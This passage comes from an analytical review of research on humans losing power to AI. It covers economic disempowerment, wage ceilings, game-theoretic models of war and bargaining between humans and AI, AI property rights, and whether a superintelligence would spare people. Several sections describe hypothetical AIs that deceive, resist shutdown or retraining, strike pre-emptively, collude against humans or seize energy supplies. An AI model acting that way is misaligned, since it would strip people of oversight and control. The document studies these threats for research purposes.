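Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave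 like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the pattern survived partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that a loss of influence over culture would be the hardest to notice. People know when they cannot find work, but culture shapes what they want, so they may not miss what they have lost. This is plausible but hard to test, because a critic could call almost any change in taste a loss that its victims cannot see.

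Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy even though the economy looks prosperous. Relative disempowerment would be enough to end human dominance if people could no longer overrule the systems making the decisions.

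### How one loss leads to another

People losing influence in one area might use their influence in another to get it back. For example, voters who had lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make people more vulnerable. People would keep their purchasing power, but they would depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have more power over what they read.

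Companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Laws and public attitudes more favorable to automation would then lead to more automation and more profit. This could happen without AI systems conspiring, and even if researchers solved alignment.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change what AI systems are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection applies to any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits and vary in how successfully they spread. AI systems meet these conditions when companies build different designs, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

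Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has every option the first has and a few others, so it will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and resist shutdown, because such systems are more likely to remain in use and be copied. Companies would also relax their supervision. After an AI has spent a year writing good advertisements to detailed instructions, a manager might give it a budget and ask only for a new campaign.

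A small advantage can be enough for an AI design to spread widely if selection is fast. Suppose a less scrupulous design starts with 1% of the market, and its use grows 20% relative to its competitors in each round of upgrades. It will have about half the market after 25 rounds. Twenty-five rounds would take more than six centuries at the pace of human generations, but about six years if companies upgraded every three months.

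But selection does not always favour selfishness. Dog breeders selected for obedience, and companies have good reason to avoid software that lies to them or empties their accounts. Courts can make it more expensive to use a system that breaks the law than one that obeys it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where nobody can detect harmful behaviour in time, or where the buyer gains from behaviour that harms someone else. For example, a company might keep an AI that cheated its customers, even if it would quickly replace one that cheated the company itself.

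### The ceiling on wages

Economists have studied the loss of economic influence in more detail than the political and cultural losses. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers. Once AI can do a job, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost:

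highest hourly wage = computing needed for an hour's work × price of computing

Suppose it costs $3 in computing to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work. A bookkeeper who asks for $20 an hour will lose the job to the machine. One who matches the $3 rate would earn $6,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which is below the US government's 2025 poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work. Bottlenecks might include growing food, producing energy and doing science, while hospitality and the arts might be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. But the cost of automating that work still limits what people can earn from it, because if their pay rose above that cost, somebody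 would automate the work.

After AI has taken over the bottlenecks, total output depends on adding human work to computing power instead of multiplying the two together. If Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, labour's share of income can be no more than:

H / (Q + H)

The supply of human labour is limited by the number of people and their skills, but computing power can keep growing. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second, and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, and eight billion people worked, labour's share of income would fall below 1% once computing power had grown about 8 million to 800 million times over. That would take roughly 23 to 30 years if computing power doubled every year. The calculation is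 very rough, since AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computers can replace people in every job. Their *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, argues that fans watch athletes because they are human, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. Restrepo replies to this kind of objection with the example of therapists. Many people prefer a human therapist, but they might change their minds if an AI system understood them better and was available at any hour.

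Physical work may also keep its value for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that perception and movement need far more computing than mathematics or logic. In this version, people keep a positive share of income for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stops growing or some essential physical work cannot be automated.

### Why wages could rise before they fall

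Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that rising wages would not prove workers were safe. They divide all work into small tasks and suppose that AI automates the simplest first. Automation raises wages at first because the economy produces more and still needs people for the remaining tasks. But as those tasks become fewer, more workers compete for each one.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to plunge when machines can do about 83%, and eventually drop by a total of around 85%. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks (about 91%), a worker earns no more than the machinery that could do the same work, even though some tasks still need people.

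The effect on wages depends on what remains to be automated and how quickly investors build new machines. If the supply of ever more complex tasks is large enough, wages can rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity, wages collapse when automation reaches it. In another scenario, a burst of automation cuts wages, but they recover as investment catches up and the remaining human work becomes scarce again. Shortages of minerals or other fixed resources worsen the outlook for wages.

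Restrepo appears more optimistic, because he proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they would in an economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation similarly returns wages to their no-automation level, if technology is otherwise unchanged. Both results therefore allow wages to fall far below a peak reached while machines were making workers more productive. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers.

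Restrepo also finds that wages could fall suddenly for particular workers. If computing power is plentiful and companies are only waiting for better software, the wages of a whole profession can drop as soon as the software works. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The numbers below are illustrative.

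| | Reports written in an hour | Lessons prepared in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 |
| AI system | 20 | 10 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but it gives up two reports for every lesson it prepares. A person gives up only half a report. The person should therefore prepare lessons and buy reports.

Suppose an hour of the AI system's time costs $15, and enough of these systems are available to do both jobs. Reports will cost 75 cents each and lessons $1.50. A person who prepares two lessons an hour earns $3, enough to buy four reports. Without trade, they could have written only one report in that hour. Trade gets them four times as many reports for the same work, but they still earn only $3 an hour.

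If the AI system's cost falls to $5 an hour, lessons will cost 50 cents and reports 25 cents. The person will then earn $1 an hour, which still buys four reports. The gain from trade is as large as before, but it won't help the person pay rent unless rents have fallen too. Rents might even rise, because the owner of a field or a power station could sell to a data centre instead of to people.

If computing were so scarce that AI systems wrote only reports, people could earn more because they would be the only ones giving lessons. Restrepo explains why this would be unlikely to last. If computing power grew rapidly while the number of people stayed fixed, the economy would soon have far too many reports and too few lessons, so some of the computing power would go into lessons. Comparative advantage helps explain which work people would do, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough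 to live on.

Restrepo's own guarantee has a similar gap. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AI and live as they did before, so AI cannot make them poorer as a group. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone must compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people would benefit from higher land prices because they own the land. The guarantee therefore depends on who owns the land and whether anyone enforces their title.

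### Whether owning capital protects people

If most income goes to the owners of machines, people could live on returns from what they own. An investment of $200,000 at a 5% return would pay $10,000 a year. Added to the bookkeeper's $6,000, that would just exceed the poverty guideline. But the Federal Reserve estimates that the poorer half of households in the US own only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, and people in many other countries own even less.

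Governments could spread ownership or income more widely. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that a small part of the extra output from AGI would be enough to compensate workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 55. If output grows to 1,000 while workers' pay falls to 5, restoring the 50 units they lost would take 5% of total output.

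Funding the payments would probably be easier than getting political agreement to make them. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. The shareholders might use it to block the payments, and workers who were no longer needed could not threaten to strike.

Ownership also protects income better than it protects control. A shareholder can receive dividends for decades without understanding what a company does. If AI systems chose the investments, negotiated the contracts and decided shareholder votes, owners would have to follow those choices closely to keep the final say. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise that much work at that speed. Even if a few thousand owners could, most people would have lost their influence to that small group, and AI systems would gain that influence if the owners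 later became unable to overrule them.

### What oil-producing states suggest

A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, is the closest existing example of a government that doesn't need its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a government can ignore most citizens and use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could make many governments more like this by moving income away from wages.

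Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, give a formula for the most a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of national output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from about 46% of output when s is 60% to less than 10% when s is 10%. To maintain its spending, a government would then have to tax something else, most likely AI companies or what people buy.

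Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela's economy has collapsed, but Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil income to provide their citizens with public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. The Saudi and Omani examples suggest that a government may keep people comfortable without giving them much say, so they are better evidence that people could lose dominance than that their welfare would fall.

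Researchers also dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields, and it has remained one while saving much of the income in a public fund. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a government gains a new source of money, if they are already in place.

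However, even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces, run its ministries and work in its ports, while a government with capable enough AI and robots might not. We can't learn from the history of oil states whether Norway's institutions would have lasted if the government had needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

### What current measurements show

The share of American income going to workers has reached a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low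 for American workers*.

AI probably explains only a small part of this fall so far. The fall is consistent with AI replacing workers, but it began long before AI could do so. Scheid (2026) puts the Bureau's measure at about 55.3% in early 2025, so roughly three-quarters of the decline since 2000 had happened by then. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the older causes. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom, though Scheid partly attributes recent gains to AI.

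AI's ability to do paid work is improving much faster than the labour share is falling. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

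The index covers only work that people can do remotely and deliver as a finished project, which leaves out nursing, construction and most management. Even if AI does well on the index, employers may not switch to it immediately. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades for some of the work computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

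AI also uses a growing share of contested resources. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

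People still direct this spending. Executives decide to build the data centres, investors pay for them and governments grant the permits, so a town that loses electricity to a data centre is competing with other people. It would be competing with AI only if AI systems decided what to build and people could no longer stop them.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

AI might also weaken people's control over their own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, which took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe for three kinds of risk:

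| Risk | What it means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant may lead a user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% of conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over important personal decisions or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

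Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In some cases Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found that users had apparently acted on a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Small rates can also affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, severe reality distortion would occur about 76,000 times.

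An AI model produced the ratings, which were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study covers only one company's product for one week, and a bad human adviser could also create three of the risks it measures. It provides little evidence about whether people as a whole are losing control of governments or markets, since someone can follow poor advice about a relationship and still vote, work and own property.

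The paper also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. If developers train or choose models to please users in the short term, they may favour systems that encourage people to hand over their judgement. Hendrycks describes this kind of selection, which could happen without anyone intending it.

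### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment do not adequately explain the social mechanisms involved. They describe how AI could make people less necessary but include little on how people would interpret this, organise against it or fight over it. They also include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

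Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to a door, which people decide whether to open and then whether to go through. Expectations can affect both decisions. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause strikes, new laws or violence long before that happened. The result might be slower automation, or a conflict in which each side used AI to defeat the other.

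This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less damaging to the claim that people would lose influence if institutions stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to resist, and argue that competition between companies and states would put whoever held back at a disadvantage. Jedlička shows that this outcome is not inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed.

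*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism. Governments focus on visible crises, so they neglect the expertise needed for slower problems. They then rely more on AI, which leaves officials with less practice and makes them rely on it even more. In the paper's simulation, human capacity declines past recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how fast it would work.

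The best reason to expect successful resistance is that democracies already serve many people whose work they don't need. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve as soldiers, but governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, partly because they vote. Courts protect the property of people who have never had a job. Economic usefulness is not the only source of political influence, and Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well laws and elections can protect people who lack it.

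But retired people live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they rely on human judges, officials and police to carry out the law. Votes might not protect a whole population that had become economically unnecessary, especially if machines also enforced the law. Irwin and colleagues recount that British wages stagnated for about forty years during the early Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but they could bargain because factories still needed them.

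People could use their present influence to write protections into law. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, charged where people use a model, wherever its owner is based. A 10% rate would add 10 cents to each dollar of use by final consumers. Korinek and Suh consider reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do all the work. Sahoo recommends guaranteed budgets for long-term planning and human deliberation on the most important public decisions.

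Each of these measures has drawbacks, and a country that adopted them alone might lose business or military power to one that did not. They would be easiest to pass while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and while several countries can agree to accept the drawbacks together.

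## What could let humans and AI share power

If people could no longer fully control AI systems, they might still be able to share power with them. Each side would decide some important matters, and neither could overrule the other. The arrangement would last only while both sides expected to do better by keeping it than by fighting. Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, because most countries that disagree do not go to war.

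### Why a deal can be better than a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon began with the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose humans and AI are competing for resources worth 1 in total. If they fought, AI would win everything with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. On average, they could expect:

AI: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

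Humans: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Any split that gives AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore at least as good as war for both sides, and usually better. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever each side's odds of winning, as long as fighting uses up or destroys things they value.

The odds of winning affect how good a deal humans get. In this example, humans keep between 0.2 and 0.4 because they might win and because the AI would lose a lot in beating them. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could almost certainly win and lose almost nothing, so it would have little reason to offer humans anything.

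In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He concludes that the common causes of war would be unusually strong.

Humans and AI could fail to agree on how to share power because they disagree about who would win a war. If AI put its own chance at 0.9 and humans put AI's chance at 0.6, AI would demand at least 0.8 of the total and humans at least 0.3, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from a test score, and no war of this kind has ever been fought. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. Some people might not bargain at all, because they assume that AI will always obey.

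### Why a promise might not hold

Two sides that agree about the odds may still go to war if they expect the odds to change. Suppose AI's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will later rise to 0.95, and war would reduce each side's expected share by 0.1. After the rise, AI could expect 0.85 from a war and would accept nothing less, so humans could expect at most 0.15. Humans might therefore fight now, while they can expect 0.2.

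AI might promise to leave humans a 0.3 share permanently, and both sides would prefer this to an immediate war. But AI would have a reason to break the promise once it was stronger, and no court or police force could make it keep the promise. This commitment problem gives humans a reason to attack first, and an AI that foresaw the attack would have a reason to strike even earlier. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a more dangerous opponent.

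A slow shift in power is easier to survive than a fast one, because AI could compensate humans in advance. If humans held all the resources before the shift and 15% afterwards, they would do better than by fighting as long as the period before the shift made up more than about 6% of the time they cared about. That is about three years for people who cared about the next fifty. A deal would be possible if the shift took a decade, but not if it took six months. Goldstein warns that AI could gain power suddenly, since new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers use more computing power, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI.

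Some of the most important bargains would change the balance of power. AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off switch, as would humans if they let AI improve itself. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities and getting better at measuring them.

He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to lose. AI systems might have none, and their data centres might be inside human cities. One of his more unusual suggestions is to give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect.

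### Rights that make peace more valuable

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The proposal depends only on whether AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

At present, an AI system's owner can delete or retrain it at will. An owner whose AI shares 40% of the owner's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, the AI would have a reason to resist, and the police would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

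| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and each end up with 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would add little, since it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

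A simple right not to be deleted might not help either. With the payoffs in the table, the right could work if it raised the AI's payoff for obeying its owners from 0 to 1,500 and left humans 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would then do better by attacking. Humans would also give something up every time they respected the right, so an AI might expect them to abolish it.

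Trade is different because both sides gain. A person might give an AI system some computing time to use as it liked, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned 5,001, slightly more than they could get from a successful attack. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a single contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because no court would be left after a breach.

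This doesn't guarantee peace, because trading is each side's best choice only when it expects the other to trade. A side that expects an attack does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights before AI is dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for a long time have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade did not stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, and all these cases involve only humans, so they may not show how trade would affect relations between humans and AI.

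The model also makes peace look safer than it is because it assumes that attacking wipes out all earlier gains. An AI that attacked after 2,000 trades would finish with 5,000 instead of the 6,000 it had already earned. A real AI might keep its earnings. It would then gain by attacking as soon as it expected fewer than 1,667 more worthwhile trades, however much it had already traded.

Impatience would have a similar effect. Salib and Goldstein write that if later gains counted for less, it would generally just take more trades for peace to become the better choice. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. Attacking might also be worth more than 5,000, since the winner could use what it had seized to produce more.

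### Whether owning property would make AI too strong

An AI that can own property can buy computers, weapons and political influence. It might trade peacefully while it prepared a treacherous turn.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to very weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which would have no reason to trade. Rights would matter for systems in between. In the model, such a system attacks at once if it has no rights, so at worst granting rights delays a war that would have happened anyway. They admit that the delay could make the war more destructive and harder for humans to win.

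This reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If developers could align a system or keep it contained, giving it property would create an avoidable danger.

To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would need human oversight to improve themselves, could not invest in weapons or political influence, and would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of trade.

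Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI attacked. In the earlier example, this could solve the commitment problem. If the system raised what AI would lose by fighting from 0.1 to 0.3, AI could expect only 0.65 from a war even with a 0.95 chance of winning. Humans could hold up to 0.35 after the change, more than the 0.2 they could get by fighting now. But the threat would work only if AI believed people would carry it out and that it could not disable the system first.

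None of this prevents a peaceful loss of dominance. Suppose AI systems began with 1% of the world's wealth and, through voluntary trade, increased it by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 3% a year. After about 30 years, AI systems would own half of the world's wealth, although humans would be more than twice as rich as before. Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal to prevent a catastrophe, and it could do that even as people gradually lost influence.

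### What the law allows in 2026

AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties, and the law treats them as property. Several American states are making this harder to change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted a law in 2022 against recognising AI as a person, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth state with such a law, though The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June.

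Some proposed state laws would rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from becoming legal persons. It would also deny them the legal right to own property, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. A Missouri bill would stop AI from owning property or holding corporate roles, Fox News reports.

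Cody Maynard, who introduced a bill in Oklahoma, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The comparison is reasonable for a tool that does only what its user makes it do. But it doesn't address Salib and Goldstein's argument about systems that make plans and resist being switched off, and declaring such a system nonsentient would not change its incentives.

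Denying AI systems legal personhood may also do little to limit their practical influence. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and fundraising to AI agents. The agents may need to buy data, negotiate licences and perhaps go to court. Their lack of personhood does not stop them from acting, though it makes it harder to decide who is responsible if they break the law.

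The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might let software control a company that has no human members. Whether or not courts would accept this, an AI could have much the same control through a human owner who approved whatever it recommended. A ban on AI owning property would still be useful, because it would leave a person with the legal power to reject the AI's recommendations.

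### What humans would have to offer

Trade can keep the peace only while both sides have something to offer. Partnerships between species show how this can work even when one side could easily harm the other.

Geladas are grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, closely related to baboons. Ethiopian wolves wander through their herds and usually leave the young monkeys alone, although they could kill them. The primatologist Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among geladas, but in only 25% elsewhere. A wolf that attacked a young gelada would risk losing a good hunting ground, because the adults can drive it away. The benefit to the monkeys is less clear.

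Humans could destroy most of the world's honeybee colonies, but we look after them because they make honey and pollinate crops. Because the difference in power is so large, this is better evidence than the arrangement between geladas and wolves that a much stronger agent might care for a weaker one. But beekeepers decide where the hives go, how much honey to take and when to replace a queen. The geladas come closer to sharing power, because they can punish a wolf that breaks the arrangement.

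There are many such partnerships in nature, but we can't estimate the chance of a good outcome with AI by counting them, because competitive exclusion has removed many of the species that lost out.

Humans have a lot to offer AI systems today, including electricity, chips, repairs and legal permission to operate. They also own almost everything an AI might want to buy. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in existing resources would give AI a reason for peace only until humans had sold them. After that, trade would give AI a reason for peace only if human work were worth buying.

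Because of comparative advantage, human labor could be worth paying for even if AI were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power for mathematics. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them would not use up the AI's limited supply.

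If the AI were short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. People need energy for food, heating and transport, and the AI could do the same repairs with less. They hope a more capable AI would be less likely to run short, since it might help build fusion reactors. But it might also find ways to use all the energy those reactors produced.

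Horses are a warning about what can happen when a useful partner becomes unnecessary. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors replaced most of them. The decline didn't require any conflict, since people bred fewer horses once feeding one cost more than its work was worth.

### Several AIs with humans in between

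Rivalry among AI systems could give humans influence even if each system were much stronger than humanity. Suppose two AIs have 45 units of strength each, humans have 10, and winning takes more than half of the total strength. Each AI needs an ally to win, and human help would be enough. Both therefore have a reason to offer humans something, and humans may accept less than the other AI would.

This influence disappears if one AI pulls too far ahead. If the two AIs have strengths of 55 and 35 and humans have 10, the leading AI can win by itself. Humans can change the outcome only if the gap between the AIs is smaller than human strength, so the AIs would have to be more evenly matched as humans fell behind. If humans had only 1 unit out of 100, a gap of 2 between the AIs would make human help irrelevant.

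Humans might keep some power by exploiting rivalries between AIs, but the AIs could also join forces against humans. Weaker human societies have faced both situations. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept much of their independence in the early eighteenth century partly by playing Britain and France against each other, and they lost much of that leverage when France gave up its territory on the North American mainland in 1763. Russia, Prussia and Austria were also rivals, but they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

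AIs might find it easier to make such agreements than those governments did. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments to one another that humans cannot. For example, two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new system to enforce a treaty. Humans could not prove their intentions in the same way, so the AIs might prefer to settle disputes without involving humans.

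Goldstein suggests making AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to act together. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Differences between AIs might therefore make them less likely to unite against humans. But AIs that could not cooperate might also fight one another, which would endanger people living near their data centres and power stations even if neither side wanted to harm them.

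Shared laws are a more promising source of protection. AIs that traded with one another would need reliable property rights. If stronger AIs seized what humans owned, a weak AI might expect to be next, which would give it a reason to defend human property. The protection would fail if the AIs could agree on a clear line between themselves and humans. European settlers in North America, for instance, enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples.

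### Whether a superintelligence would spare humanity cheaply

A superintelligence that needed nothing from humans might still spare them if it cared about them even slightly. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by letting the Earth keep its share.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answered this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compared expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford to give the money away, but that doesn't give him a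 reason to do so. Likewise, a superintelligence that did not care about life on Earth would have no reason to give up even a small amount of sunlight to preserve it.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave people the resources they need just because it could easily spare them. But his reply doesn't show that an AI would have no concern for people. Rich people give money to strangers and to wildlife, and an AI trained on human writing might pick up some of the same concern. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an AI would learn to care about in training, which nobody can yet predict reliably.

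A superintelligence might also have to give up much more to leave room for humans than the share of sunlight suggests. It would start on Earth, where it would find nearly all the factories, mines and power stations it could use. Working around several billion people could slow its expansion into space. It might also consider it risky to leave them free, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

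An AI that cared only slightly about humanity might look for a way to preserve it that uses fewer resources. It could keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or store enough information to recreate humans later. Either might satisfy an AI that wanted the species to continue, but almost everyone alive would still die.

Even if it spared everyone, this would not be sharing power. Mountain gorillas have increased to more than 1,000, partly because rangers guard them and vets treat their injuries. But the gorillas have no say in where their parks end, and could do nothing if people stopped protecting them. People spared by a superintelligence would be in the same position, however kindly it treated them. They would keep their share only as long as the AI wanted them to, whereas in Fearon's model humans keep theirs because the AI would lose a lot by taking it.

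## Whether people would hand over control by choice

People could also deliberately give AI the final say, rather than lose it in a war or through a slow decline in influence that nobody intends. Some researchers who work to prevent an AI takeover think a handover to a well-aligned AI would be one of the better outcomes still available. Opponents of a handover think people would lose something essential by giving up control, even if everyone lived well afterward.

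### Tasks, decisions and the final say

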